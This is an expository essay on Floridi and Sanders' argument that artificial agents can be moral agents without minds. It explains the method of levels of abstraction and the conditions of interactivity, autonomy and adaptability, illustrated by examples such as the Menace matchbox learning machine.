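# Mind-less morality: the levels-of-abstraction argument that artificial agents can be moral agents

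## The question of whether a machine can be a moral agent

Mind-less morality is the thesis that something can be a moral agent without mental states, free will or responsibility for what it does. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders, both then at Oxford, proposed it in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They were mainly concerned with software but meant the thesis to cover animals and organisations too. A moral agent is an entity that can be the source of morally good or bad action, and a moral patient is an entity that can be the recipient of it. When someone pulls a drowning swimmer from the water, the rescuer is the agent and the swimmer is the patient. The dispute is over whether an agent needs anything more, such as a mind.

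Philosophers have mostly reserved moral agency for human beings, and the older exceptions were supernatural. *Angels and artifacts*, a paper on moral agents in the age of computer networks, notes that Aristotle considered the Greek gods as possible moral agents and Aquinas considered the angels. Angels might not have been independent enough of God for their choices to count as their own, and much the same worry now applies to programs and their programmers.

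### Agents and patients

Call the class of all moral agents A and the class of all moral patients P. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2011), a Cambridge University Press reissue of the paper, opens with the five ways in which the two classes could be related. They could have no members in common, which the text dismisses as utterly unrealistic. P could be a proper part of A, or the two could overlap while each kept some members of its own. Both of those arrangements require at least one agent that could never be a patient, and the only example on offer is something like Aristotle's God, which affects the world while nothing affects it. Floridi and Sanders set such a being aside because they cannot see what part it would play in guiding human conduct. Two relations remain:

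- On the standard view, A = P. Whatever can act morally can also be on the receiving end of moral action, and the reverse. Floridi finds this view in Kant and in much Christian ethics.
- On the non-standard view, A ⊊ P. Every agent is also a patient, but some patients, most obviously animals, are not agents.

According to Floridi, the debate since the 1960s has been almost entirely about the size of P, the class of moral patients. Environmental ethicists extended it to animals, to all living things, and in some theories to soil and water. The more a theory included, the "greener" or "deeper" it seemed. Hardly anyone tried to expand A, the class of moral agents. If anything, A shrank, because secular philosophers stopped counting gods and angels as agents. This left only human beings responsible for how a growing range of patients was treated.

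Business ethics was a partial exception, since it came to treat companies, partnerships and governments as agents in their own right. But Floridi points out in *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope* that two conditions still applied. An agent had to be an individual, and it had to be human or reducible to an identifiable group of humans, who remained inside it "like ghosts in the legal machine". The first condition hides what he calls distributed morality, the good or harm that emerges from many local interactions among several agents, and the second excludes software that acts independently of its makers.

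None of this proves that A is too small. The two classes need not be similar in size, and a critic can reply that A did not grow because nothing else qualified. Trouble with computers made the question urgent.

### Harm that nobody chose

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), philosophers usually hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had some control over it, was able to consider the consequences, and was free to act otherwise. Computing makes all three conditions harder to establish. The classic case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part. One operator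 had grown so used to cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. The failings might not have been fatal without one another, so Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, a difficulty ethicists call the problem of many hands.

By 2000 a good deal of ordinary software had the same features in a milder form. Teams wrote it to requirements that other people had drawn up, and managers' decisions could matter as much as programmers'. The teams also built in bought components of uncertain origin and quality, and then someone else maintained the result for years. Floridi and Sanders (2001), in *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, added some difficulties that were newer at the time. An engineer who supplied a program on a disk had a contract with the user and answered for its performance. A program that arrives at the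 click of a mouse, perhaps without the user noticing, has no point of sale and may come with no specification. Some programs make choices at random, and the giver of a coin is hardly responsible for what people decide by tossing it. Others adapt with experience. Here their example was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which they said had "learnt" from volumes of games, so that its programmers were only indirectly responsible for the win. (It was a poor choice, since Deep Blue won largely by brute search.)

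Two different problems are easily confused here. In the Therac-25 case, many people fell short, and the problem is how to divide the blame among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that responsibility does not vanish in such cases. When a program changes its behaviour after release, however, nobody may have done anything wrong, which could support talk of harm without a responsible human. Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" in 2004, arguing that the less people can control a machine or intervene in what it does, the less one can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

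### Artificial evil

Moral philosophers traditionally distinguish moral evil, which responsible human beings cause, as in war or torture, from natural evil, such as an earthquake or a flood, which arises without human action. Floridi and Sanders observed in 2001 that the boundary moves. Smallpox was a natural evil for most of history, but any future death from it would be a moral evil, because people can now prevent it. If this pattern holds, technology should slowly turn all natural evil into moral evil. They claimed that computing also creates a third kind, artificial evil. In one example, an ambulance is stuck in traffic and an innocent person dies. In another, a monitor restarts during an operation because its software clashes with other programs, and the patient is at greater risk until it comes back. They wrote that calling these cases "bad luck" or a "technical incident" is simply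 admitting ignorance.

To classify such cases, they sorted agents by two properties. At this stage, they counted any system that initiates a change in its environment as an agent. An agent is artificial if it first came into existence through human intervention. It is autonomous if it has some control over its own states and actions and pursues its own goals without the direct intervention of other agents, and heteronomous otherwise.

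| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | a person, an animal, an angel | a robot, a software virus, a webbot (a program that carries out tasks online) |
| Heteronomous | a flood, an earthquake | traffic, inflation, pollution |

Artificial evil is evil that comes from artificial agents. Moral evil comes from natural autonomous agents that are responsible for what they do, and natural evil comes from all other natural agents.

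One objection is that artificial evil is really moral evil, since people built the things that cause it. Floridi and Sanders accept this for heteronomous agents, and treat pollution as an extension of what people do. They reject it for autonomous agents because the maker of such a program is more like a parent than the user of a tool. Parents may deserve part of the blame for what a child does, but the child's misdeeds do not normally count as theirs. On this view, evil can be "gratuitous", meaning that it has a source and a victim but nobody is to blame.

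I would not put much weight on the comparison as it stands.

Unlike parents, engineers write specifications for what they create. The concession about heteronomous agents also weakens the argument considerably. The paper lists traffic among these agents, and a monitor that reboots over a software conflict is hardly pursuing its own goals, so both opening examples seem to count as moral evil again. The parent comparison fits adaptive software best, but in 2001 Floridi and Sanders described existing artificial agents as fairly simple, predictable and controllable.

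The same paper proposed a way to define good and evil inside a computer system. The state S of the system is the values of all its data, including programs. People choose an ordering of the possible states, which Floridi and Sanders call an entropy structure, where S₁ < S₂ means that S₂ is worse than S₁. An action is good if none of its possible transitions leads to a worse state, and evil if at least one does. A virus that deletes useful files is evil by this test, while a routine that clears out inaccessible data is not. Choosing the ordering takes human judgement, but after that, whether an action is evil can be settled by proof or counterexample. The rule is harsh, because a single bad transition makes an action evil even if it does no damage in every other case.

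### Information ethics

This idea of damage belongs to information ethics, the general moral theory that Floridi was developing over the same years. He calls it an "ontocentric, patient-oriented, ecological macroethics". It is a macroethics because it is a general theory rather than a code for one profession, and patient-oriented because it starts from whatever an action affects. Life-centred environmental ethics values life and counts suffering as bad. Information ethics instead values existence and counts entropy as bad, where entropy means the destruction or corruption of anything that exists, not the thermodynamic quantity. Every entity, described as a bundle of information, therefore has some moral worth, though it may be tiny and other concerns can override it. In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) imagines two Earths that differ only in that a stone and a data file have perished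 on one of them, and he judges the Earth where they survive to be slightly better.

If everything that exists is a moral patient, then every artificial agent is a patient too, as the non-standard view requires. People with a narrower idea of patients cannot use this argument. *Artificial Moral Patients*, for instance, defends the claim that an AI system must have a mind before anyone can have a duty to benefit it or not to harm it. If mindless programs can nevertheless be moral agents, then a program can do wrong although nobody can wrong it. Such a program would be an agent but not a patient, a possibility that Floridi and Sanders had set aside as supernatural. One can accept their thesis about agents without information ethics, but then the choice is no longer limited to their two relations between agents and patients.

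### The thesis of 2004 and its rivals

Floridi and Sanders call the choice of which features of a system to observe a level of abstraction. They argue that a system is a moral agent if, at the chosen level, it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes, and if it can also do good or harm. In the 2004 abstract, they describe such an agent as "not necessarily exhibiting free will, mental states or responsibility".

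Floridi and Sanders argue that machines can be moral agents without claiming that they think or feel. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* presents the approach as a way to avoid the question of whether they do, which it traces back at least to Montaigne and Descartes. In their earlier paper on artificial evil, Floridi and Sanders had already said they were not suggesting that the software of the day could pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. They call a program accountable, meaning that it is the source of the good or harm, but they don't call it responsible or claim that it deserves blame. Their approach enlarges the class of moral agents, which they acknowledge as a drawback.

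Floridi and Sanders published a first paper on artificial evil in 1999 and a fuller one in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2001. Their paper on moral agents followed in *Minds and Machines* in August 2004. It became the basis of chapter 7 of Floridi's 2013 book, which covers artificial evil in chapter 9. A revised version came out in 2014 as *Artificial agents and their moral nature* and was reprinted in 2021. The 2004 abstract describes scope for mindless moral agents particularly in computer ethics, which the later abstract changes to information ethics. The Scopus database lists 716 citations of the 2004 paper, and Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, assess its case for treating AI systems as moral agents.

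Opponents disagree with the argument in different ways, most of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Johnson holds that computers lack mental states and so cannot be moral agents, although they carry the intentions of their designers and users. Véliz calls them "moral zombies", which may act like moral agents but are not sentient. Stahl objects that they do not understand the information they process and therefore cannot reason morally. Dennett sets a stricter condition than Floridi and Sanders but would also grant more, since he holds that a computer able to reflect on its own beliefs and desires could be morally responsible. Sullins counts a robot as a moral agent if it works without direct control, appears to act on intentions and fills a role that carries duties, as a nurse does. Bryson thinks that a society could choose to treat machines as moral agents, but sees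 no coherent reason to build machines that would compete with people for that status. As his title suggests, Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, would classify artefacts as moral factors instead. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses levels of abstraction for the opposite purpose, to show differences between humans and computers, and examines whether a program that rewrites itself could ever release its designer from responsibility.

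## How the method of levels of abstraction works

For Floridi and Sanders, whether something is a moral agent depends on the level of abstraction at which one describes it. Their paper gives this term an exact meaning and introduces it with a conversation that a newcomer overhears without knowing its subject. Anne, a collector and potential buyer, says that the object has an anti-theft device, stays in a garage when not in use and has had only one owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, says that the engine is not the original, the body has fresh paint and the leather is very worn. Carole, an economist, says that the old engine consumed too much, the market value is stable and spare parts are expensive. They are probably talking about a car, though a motorcycle or even an aeroplane would fit. Their descriptions do not contradict one another because each speaker attends to different features.

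### Observables and levels

The smallest unit of the method is a typed variable, which consists of a name and a type, the set of all values the variable may take. In *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2008), Floridi explains that two typed variables are the same only if their names and types both match. Some apparent variables have no well-defined values. For example, nobody can define one for the beauticians who remove hair from exactly those people who do not remove their own, because such a beautician would have to remove her own hair if and only if she did not.

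An observable is a typed variable plus a statement of which feature of the system it represents, where the system is whatever is under study. Suppose Peter and Ann each use a variable h, which takes rational numbers, for a person's height, but Peter measures in feet and Ann in metres. They have the same typed variable but different observables, because they get different numbers for the same person. *The Logic of Design as a Conceptual Logic of Information* (Floridi, 2017) gives a real example. NASA lost the $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team of engineers used imperial units and another used metric ones. Despite the name, an observable need not be something that anyone can see or measure, since the system could be, for example, the Greek gods.

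A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables, in no particular order. Floridi and Sanders name three observables for each speaker, treating Anne as an owner, Ben as a mechanic and Carole as an insurer. They leave the types open, so the values here are only illustrative:

- Anne = {security: (device, none); method of storage: (garage, street); owner history: (one owner, several)}
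- Ben = {engine condition: (original, replaced); external body condition: (old paint, new paint); internal condition: (good, worn, very worn)}
- Carole = {running cost: (low, high); market value: (falling, stable, rising); maintenance cost: (low, high)}

Observables with finitely many values, like these nine, are discrete, and the rest are analogue.

The types usually allow values or combinations of values that can't occur. If each of the four traffic lights at a junction can be green, the types allow all four to be green at once, which never happens at a working junction. The analyst therefore adds a behaviour, a condition that only the possible combinations of values satisfy. For a height h in feet, the behaviour might be 0 < h < 9. A level together with a behaviour is called a moderated level.

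Giving each observable a value for an actual system produces a model of that system. Anne's model of the vehicle is (device, garage, one owner). Adopting a level commits a theory to certain types of thing, while accepting a model commits it to specific instances of them. Floridi compares the first to deciding on a kind of car and the second to buying a particular one. The level also determines which questions have answers. Anne observes only security, storage and ownership, so she cannot find out whether the engine is original.

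By the same reasoning, a question asked without a level of abstraction has no answer. Floridi reads Kant's puzzle about whether the world is finite or infinite this way, because both answers treat a feature of the description as a feature of the world in itself. "Is this program an agent?" would also have no answer until the speaker states a level.

### Higher and lower levels

Delia now joins the conversation as a buyer, and her level contains all of Anne's observables and all of Ben's. Her level is lower, or more concrete, than either of theirs, and theirs are higher, or more abstract. A lower level yields a model with more information, so "higher" here does not mean better or more advanced. (Floridi's 2017 version of the story has a small slip. The buyer there learns that the vehicle is expensive to maintain, which only the economist's level covers.)

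A gradient of abstractions, which the 2004 paper on moral agents calls an interface, is a collection of levels for studying one system. In the full definition from 2008, it consists of finitely many moderated levels L₀, L₁, ... and a relation R between the observables of each pair. The relation from Lⱼ to Lᵢ must be the relation from Lᵢ to Lⱼ read backwards. The behaviours must also agree. If pᵢ is the behaviour at Lᵢ, the relation R translates it into a condition on the values c at Lⱼ:

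P(c) holds if and only if there is some a at Lᵢ such that R(a, c) and pᵢ(a).

The behaviour pⱼ must imply P. Put less formally, whatever the lower level permits has to correspond to something that the higher level permits.

A driver needs only one observable to describe a traffic light, colour, whose type is {red, amber, green}. Someone building the light needs a lower level with an observable for wavelength, whose values are positive real numbers. The behaviour at that level restricts the wavelength to one of three bands, and the relation between the two levels links each colour to its band. If the behaviour also allowed blue light, the levels would no longer agree, because the driver's level has no colour that corresponds to blue.

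In a nested gradient like this one, the levels form a sequence, and each is related only to its neighbours. Every value at a lower level corresponds to exactly one value at the next level up, and every higher-level value corresponds to at least one value below. For example, many wavelengths count as red, but none counts as both red and green.

In a disjoint gradient, the levels have no observables in common and no relations between them. Anne's, Ben's and Carole's levels form one. Floridi also uses a version of chess in which an observer sees only which file, or column, each piece stands on. A rook that moves along its file seems to stay where it is, a bishop looks like a rook moving sideways, and captures appear to happen at random. A second observer sees only the ranks, or rows. Together the two views restore the ordinary game, and the apparent randomness disappears because it came from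 the missing observables.

In theory, the two kinds of gradient, disjoint and nested, are interchangeable. For example, Anne's and Ben's levels are disjoint, but adding Ben's observables to Anne's gives Delia's level, which forms a nested pair with Anne's.

A property can also be absent at one level and appear at a lower one. Floridi's *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test* (2010) explains emergence this way. A level with the single observable {head, tail} describes one toss of a coin, so one cannot ask at that level whether the coin is fair. At a lower level, with observables for the number of tosses and the list of results, one can assess fairness statistically, although the coin has not changed.

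### States and transitions

Agents do things, so the method also needs a way to describe change. The state of a system, at a given level, is the set of values its observables have at one moment. A transition takes the system from one state to another. A transition system is a non-empty set of states together with a family of transitions. A transition is external if it takes input from the environment or yields output to it, and internal otherwise.

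Putting the vehicle in the garage, for example, takes a driver as input. It leaves the vehicle there with the engine off and the anti-theft device on, and does not alter the history of owners. A transition may also be non-deterministic and can then lead from one state to any of several others. After the vehicle is in the garage, the observable "in use" could still have either value, because the driver may be sitting there listening to the radio.

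Now suppose that the vehicle accelerates from rest to 60 miles per hour, and compare two levels:

- Higher level = {speed}
- Lower level = {speed, time, accelerator position, petrol consumption}

At the higher level, the event is a change in the vehicle's speed from 0 to 60. No input appears, so the transition is internal and the vehicle seems to speed up by itself. At the lower level, the driver's pressure on the accelerator appears as an input, so the same acceleration is an external transition. Floridi's general rule is that the same transition may be internal at a higher level and external at a lower one.

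The higher-level description is true, since the vehicle did go from 0 to 60. But the transition counts as "internal" only because the chosen observables include no input or output. This doesn't mean that the car had no driver, only that the description leaves the driver out. The distinction matters for the theory of agents because Floridi and Sanders define autonomy through internal transitions.

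### From computer science to philosophy

The method comes from formal methods, a branch of computer science that uses discrete mathematics to specify and analyse information systems. Engineers build complex systems in levels to keep them manageable, but they then need to know that the whole system will still work correctly. Computer scientists use a technique called simulation to relate the levels and show that their behaviour conforms. In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, a research report that sets out most of the same definitions, Floridi and Sanders (2004) say that simulation inspired their gradient, and they made this conformity part of its definition. Gobbo and Benini later reworked the method in category theory, a more abstract branch of mathematics, in *The Minimal Levels of Abstraction in the History of Modern Computing*.

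Abstraction in computer science differs somewhat from abstraction in mathematics. Colburn and Shute, whose account Floridi builds on, say that mathematicians neglect information while programmers hide it. Floridi prefers to say that programmers select information, because they choose what will be observable.

Discrete systems need such a method because small changes in them can have large effects. In physics, a slight change in one quantity usually produces a slight change in the result, and differential equations describe how the quantities vary together. In a program, changing a single value may alter the behaviour completely. Floridi therefore describes a discrete system exactly at one level and then moves to more detailed levels, and he claims that his formalism does for discrete systems what the calculus does for analogue ones. That claim seems too generous, because the calculus includes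 techniques for working out answers, whereas the method provides a test of whether levels agree but no procedure for finding useful ones. He concedes that the method offers no "conceptual 'mechanics'" for solving philosophical problems.

Floridi also reports that he and Sanders developed the method because they were struggling to define agents. He mentions this to answer the suspicion that he had picked examples to suit a ready-made method, and it does. But it also makes the definition of an agent weak evidence for the method, since he and Sanders developed the two together.

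### Turing's test as a fixed level

Floridi's best precedent is Alan Turing, who in 1950 replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test. People similarly set a driving test instead of defining an acceptable driver by eyesight, reaction time and coordination.

Turing began with an imitation game. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y, puts questions to them by teleprinter and tries to work out which is which. Floridi describes the game with three disjoint levels:

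- The first has one observable for the outcome, with the type {right, wrong}.
- The second has one observable for the interrogator's guess, with the type {(man, woman), (woman, man)}, where the first place in each pair is for X and the second for Y.
- The third has one observable for the conversation. Its value is a finite sequence of triples, each made up of a question, the player who received it and the response.

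In the test, a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. "As often" implies repeated games and a statistical comparison, so for j games the observable must record j guesses and j conversations. A further observable gives the answer to the ultimate question.

None of these observables describes how a player arrived at a response. At this level, a machine that understands its answers is indistinguishable from one that does not if both give the same answers equally often. Turing fixed the level before stating what a machine must do to pass. Critics who say the test should cover creativity or spontaneity are proposing a different level, and under Floridi's method they must say which observables they would add. The Loebner competition, in which a panel of people questions the machines by computer in real time, is in this sense a different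 test from Turing's.

The method helps people say exactly what they disagree about, but it gives Turing's critics no reason to accept his level. Floridi is also unsure whether finer and finer levels can always capture a complex system more accurately, and he mentions the mind and society as possible exceptions. If the mind is an exception, that would hurt Floridi and Sanders's argument less than it would hurt a theory of thinking, because they want to describe moral agents without settling questions about minds.

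### Organisation, explanation and conceptual schemes

Scientists and philosophers already talked about levels in several other ways, and Floridi distinguishes his own from three of them.

Levels of organisation are layers that supposedly exist in the system itself, whether or not anyone describes it. Floridi thinks the view that systems have such layers is probably untenable, and he does not rely on it. His levels are levels of description, so Carole's level is a way of describing the car in economic terms, not an economic layer of the car.

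Levels of explanation reflect the purposes and knowledge of different people. A user wants to know how to operate a program, while a programmer wants to know how the machine executes it. The best-known scheme of this general kind comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, the algorithm it uses and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. Floridi complains that Marr and others choose a level of analysis because it matches a supposed level of organisation, without justifying that level of organisation. But Floridi's own boundary between levels of explanation and levels of abstraction is not very sharp. He writes that levels of explanation do not strictly concern the system or its model, but soon afterwards calls them an important kind of level of abstraction. After all, someone writing a user's manual selects observables, just as Ben does.

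The third comparison is with conceptual schemes, whole ways of organising experience that supposedly divide one culture or period from another. The philosopher Donald Davidson attacked the idea that people could be trapped in schemes that nobody else could translate. Floridi replies that people are not trapped in levels, and that levels do not depend on language. A thermometer operates at a fixed level, but people can change theirs, as Anne would if she learned about engines. Two levels may still be untranslatable. For example, a list of a wine's acidity, colour and fruit does not yield its price or supplier. Floridi denies that the freedom to choose a level makes his view relativist, because some levels serve a given purpose better than others.

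### Van Leeuwen's annotations

In 2014 the computer scientist Jan van Leeuwen questioned whether a set of observables is enough to specify a level. He proposed adding annotations, which lie outside the formal definition and indicate what perspective to take on the level. They would express meaning that the observables leave out and help reconcile Floridi's method with other approaches to abstraction. He applied the extended method to abstract machines and gave an example with an unbounded number of levels.

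Floridi had already answered part of this criticism. He wrote in 2008 that a level whose variables were simply called x, y and z would bring "only obscurity", which is why every observable includes a statement of what it represents. But each statement covers only one observable, and the definition doesn't include the purpose of the whole set. If a thief looks at the vehicle's security, storage and owner history, as Anne does, they are using the same level, because sets with the same members are identical, even though a model that satisfies Anne may be useless for stealing the car.

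The 2008 paper says that people develop models "for some purpose", but its diagram of a theory contains only a system, a level, a model and a structure. The 2017 diagram adds a box for purpose, and Floridi now calls levels "teleologically oriented", meaning that a purpose guides the choice of level. This is close to what van Leeuwen wanted, although purpose still lies outside the definition of a level. The unbounded example is a separate problem, because the 2008 definition covers only finite gradients. This problem hardly affects the argument about moral agents, which requires only a few levels.

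The speed example has another gap that matters more for that argument. Nothing in the set {speed, time, accelerator position, petrol consumption} marks the accelerator's position as an input. The acceleration is external if the pedal belongs to the environment. But if the pedal belongs to the vehicle, its position is part of the vehicle's state, and the acceleration could count as internal again unless the driver's foot is also included in the set. Two people could therefore agree on all four observables and still disagree about whether the car sped up by itself.

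A level of abstraction needs a note saying where the system ends and its environment begins. This could be an annotation of the kind van Leeuwen proposed, or part of the interpretation of each observable. Either addition is easy and leaves the rest of the method intact. But anyone who calls a program autonomous at some level has to state that boundary as well as the observables, because moving the boundary can change whether the program counts as autonomous.

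## Three conditions for being an agent: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

To find a suitable level of abstraction for agents, Floridi and Sanders start with a human being, whom everyone counts as a moral agent, and leave out nearly everything about her. Floridi calls her Alice in his 2013 book *The Ethics of Information*. At the most abstract level he considers, Alice is a system within an environment, and over time she starts a change in it, has an effect on it or exerts power over it.

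At this level, Alice does not differ from an earthquake, which also changes its surroundings. Floridi thinks a level this abstract should give that result. But he also thinks earthquakes can hardly count as agents, so the level must leave out too much. In 2001, he and Sanders had accepted this level as enough and included floods and earthquakes in their table of agents, but the later theory uses "agent" more narrowly.

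Floridi offers little argument for the narrowing beyond the oddity of calling an earthquake an agent. He says that the right level of abstraction is "probably" one that adds interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, and he cites earlier writers on artificial morality who broadly agree. He calls the result an "effective characterization", which holds only at a stated level, rather than a strict definition. Defining a term by necessary and sufficient conditions works when everyone tacitly assumes the same level, but people have no shared level for "agent".

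### The conditions in terms of states and transitions

Interactivity means that a system and its environment can act on each other. In terms of transition systems, some of the system's transitions are external, meaning that they take input or yield output. Floridi's examples include robots in a car plant, where the agent and the patient are active at the same time. The condition excludes anything that appears to the observer to be sealed off from its surroundings. The abstract of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* defines interactivity slightly differently, as "response to stimulus by change of state". A device that recorded everything around it but affected nothing would meet that definition, but not the one that requires the system and its environment to act on each other.

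A system is autonomous if it can change its state without an interaction directly causing the change. It therefore needs at least two states and some internal transitions between them. This condition excludes devices that only react, such as a light switch, which has two states but stays in one until somebody presses it. Autonomy in this sense is unrelated to Kant's, in which a rational being gives itself the moral law. Floridi says that autonomy gives an agent some complexity and some independence from its environment and its builders. The complexity can be very slight, since even a lamp that flickered on and off by itself would meet the condition.

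Adaptability means that a system's interactions can change its transition rules. A transition rule determines the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and any input. A machine with fixed rules may still behave differently from day to day because its state or input differs. An adaptable system can respond differently to the same state and input because of its past interactions. Floridi borrows examples from Mitchell's 1997 textbook on machine learning, such as programs that learn to detect fraudulent credit-card transactions and vehicles that learn to drive on public roads. The condition excludes most machinery and any program whose rules do not change with use.

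All three conditions concern what a system *can* do. But Floridi insists that an observer judge these properties only through the observables at the chosen level of abstraction, so an ability that never shows up in them does not count at that level.

### Thirty seconds of video

To show what each condition contributes, Floridi imagines watching various things through an ordinary video camera for about 30 seconds. This level leaves out touch, long-term effects and whatever the viewer already knows about the things on the screen. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations, which the 2013 book fills in as follows:

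| Example | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | no | no | no |
| ? | no | no | yes |
| Pendulum | no | yes | no |
| Solar system, closed system | no | yes | yes |
| Postbox, mill | yes | no | no |
| Thermostat | yes | no | yes |
| Juggernaut | yes | yes | no |
| Alice | yes | yes | yes |

Only Alice is an agent at this level. Floridi explains few of the entries, but the reasons for most are easy to reconstruct. The pendulum keeps swinging although nobody on the screen is pushing it. A postbox only takes in letters, and a mill turns only when something drives it. The juggernaut crushes whatever lies in its path, and nothing it meets changes the way it moves.

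The rock needs more care. Floridi points out that it would be interactive at a much finer level, because it reflects light, and also over a much longer period, because it erodes. (The camera can film the rock only because it reflects light, but no observable at this level records that fact.)

Floridi leaves a question mark in one row because he finds it hard to conceive of something that adapts without being interactive or autonomous. The solar system deserves a question mark too, because a system adapts, by definition, when its *interactions* change its rules, and a closed system has no interactions. It is also hard to see how anyone could detect a change in the rules from half a minute of planetary motion. The thermostat's classification is doubtful as well, since Floridi says a few pages later that a hospital thermostat is neither autonomous nor adaptive.

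If the solar system is removed from the table, every adaptable system left in it is also interactive. This follows from the wording of the 2004 abstract, because anything whose rules change through interaction must respond to its environment. Under that wording, the three conditions reduce to two independent ones, autonomy and adaptability. If interactivity is instead defined as mutual, it still adds the requirement that the system affect its surroundings.

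Alice's entry is open to doubt because 30 seconds may be too short to show that she adapts. A viewer might see her answer a question and then scratch her ear unprompted, which would establish interactivity and autonomy. To see her adapt, the viewer would have to watch her meet the same situation at least twice and handle it differently because of the earlier occasion. If she were asleep, the viewer would see her steady breathing and put her in the same row as the pendulum. Floridi seems to be relying on what everyone knows about people, although the level of abstraction is supposed to exclude that knowledge. He is more careful in his longest example about how much an observer has to see.

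### A learning machine made of matchboxes

In 1960 Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing at the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, was a senior lecturer in surgical science at Edinburgh. His real interest was machine intelligence, but his post did little to help him get computer time, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in *Machine Learning Explained* (2017). Michie therefore built a learning machine out of matchboxes and coloured beads. He called it Menace, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, after the game Americans call tic-tac-toe. He first described it in 1961 and gave a second account in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963).

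Menace always plays first, as O, and uses a box for each position in which it must choose a move. It would need 2,201 boxes if every position had its own, but Michie let positions that are rotations or mirror images of one another share a box. Brooks counts 304 boxes on this scheme: one for the opening move, 12 for Menace's second move, 108 for its third and 183 for its fourth. Its fifth move needs no box because only one square is left. Michie reported 287 boxes, but people who have since rebuilt the machine generally arrive at 304, which is also the number Floridi gives.

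Each colour of bead stands for a square on the board. When it is Menace's turn, a human operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward. A V-shaped partition at the front catches one bead, and the operator puts an O on the square that matches its colour. The operator leaves the box open and repeats the procedure at the next turn. When the game is over, the operator updates each open box according to the result:

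- After a loss, the operator takes away the bead that determined the move.
- After a draw, the operator puts it back with one more of the same colour.
- After a win, the operator puts it back with three more of the same colour.

The opening box shows how this changes Menace's play. An empty board offers only three essentially different moves (a corner, the middle of a side, or the centre), and the box starts with 12 beads, four for each move. Suppose Menace opens in a corner, which has a chance of 4/12, or about 33 percent. If it loses, three of the remaining 11 beads are corner beads, so the chance of a corner opening next time falls to 3/11, or 27 percent. After a draw it rises to 5/13, or 38 percent, and after a win to 7/15, or 47 percent. In general, if n of the N beads in a box have the colour that came up, the chance of the same move goes from n/N to (n + r)/(N + r), where r is −1 for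 a loss, 1 for a draw and 3 for a win.

Later boxes start with fewer beads. Michie supplied three of each colour for the second move, two for the third and one for the fourth, because a late move is more likely than an early one to have decided the game. A typical fourth-move box therefore holds three beads of different colours. If the move drawn leads to defeat, its chance of being chosen again immediately drops from 1/3 to zero. The method is still crude, because a good opening move loses a bead whenever a later blunder leads to defeat.

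Whether Menace stops losing depends on the opponent it trains against, although Floridi writes that after enough games it becomes impossible for it to choose a losing move. Brooks simulated the machine for 4,000 games at a time against different players, then tested it with the learning switched off. Menace learned to draw every game against a perfect player, usually within about 200 games. But after training against a player that moved at random, it still lost 72 percent of its games against the perfect one, only slightly less than the 76 percent it lost with no training. Michie had seen a similar result when he programmed a computer to play the game. Neither of his two trial runs against random play produced an infallible player, and he suspected that the rewards and penalties were so strong that the program formed early preferences that later games never fully corrected.

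Menace can also run out of beads. In Chalkdust's *Menace*, Oliver Child describes training a simulated version against a perfect opponent, which beat it often enough to empty some of its boxes. When Menace reaches an empty box, players say that it "resigns". An empty box does little harm if its position is rare, but Menace can't play at all if the opening box is empty. Child therefore gave that box more beads, which slowed learning.

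If anything, this makes Menace a better example of adaptability, because Floridi wants a system whose way of operating depends critically on its experience. Two copies of Menace can start with identical beads and end up playing quite differently because they faced different opponents.

### Menace at three levels

Floridi distinguishes the state of the game, which is the position on the board, from the state of Menace, which also includes the contents of every box and a list of the boxes used so far in the current game. He then describes the machine at three levels, each taking in more than the one before.

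At the single-game level, an observer sees the board at each turn and the result, but not the boxes. The board after X's move is Menace's input, and the board after O's move is its output, so Menace is interactive. Floridi also counts it as autonomous, noting that its choice of move appears non-deterministic. But the observer cannot tell from one game how Menace chooses or whether it would choose differently next time, so at this level Menace is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

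At the tournament level, the observer sees a whole series of games and can apply statistics to them. In Brooks's simulations, an untrained Menace won 59 percent of its games against a random player, and one that had trained against that player for 4,000 games won 86 percent. If the opponent is still moving at random, the improvement must come from Menace. Its rule for choosing moves seems to have changed through play, so at this level it is adaptable as well as interactive and autonomous, and is therefore an agent.

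At the system level, the observer sees the games and also the boxes, the beads and the operator's instructions, which are the matchbox equivalent of a program's code. Menace remains interactive and autonomous, according to Floridi, but it is no longer adaptable. The reason is easiest to see in symbols. Let n(b, m) be the number of beads for move m in box b, and let N(b) be the total number of beads in that box. The chance that Menace will play m is then

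n(b, m) / N(b),

and this formula is the same before the first game and after the thousandth. The instructions for adding and removing beads stay the same too. Only the numbers of beads change, and they are part of the machine's state. The observer of the tournament cannot see the beads, so the only thing to write down is a probability for each move in each position, and those probabilities drift. One observer describes a changing rule and the other describes a fixed rule working on changing contents, and both are right about the same games.

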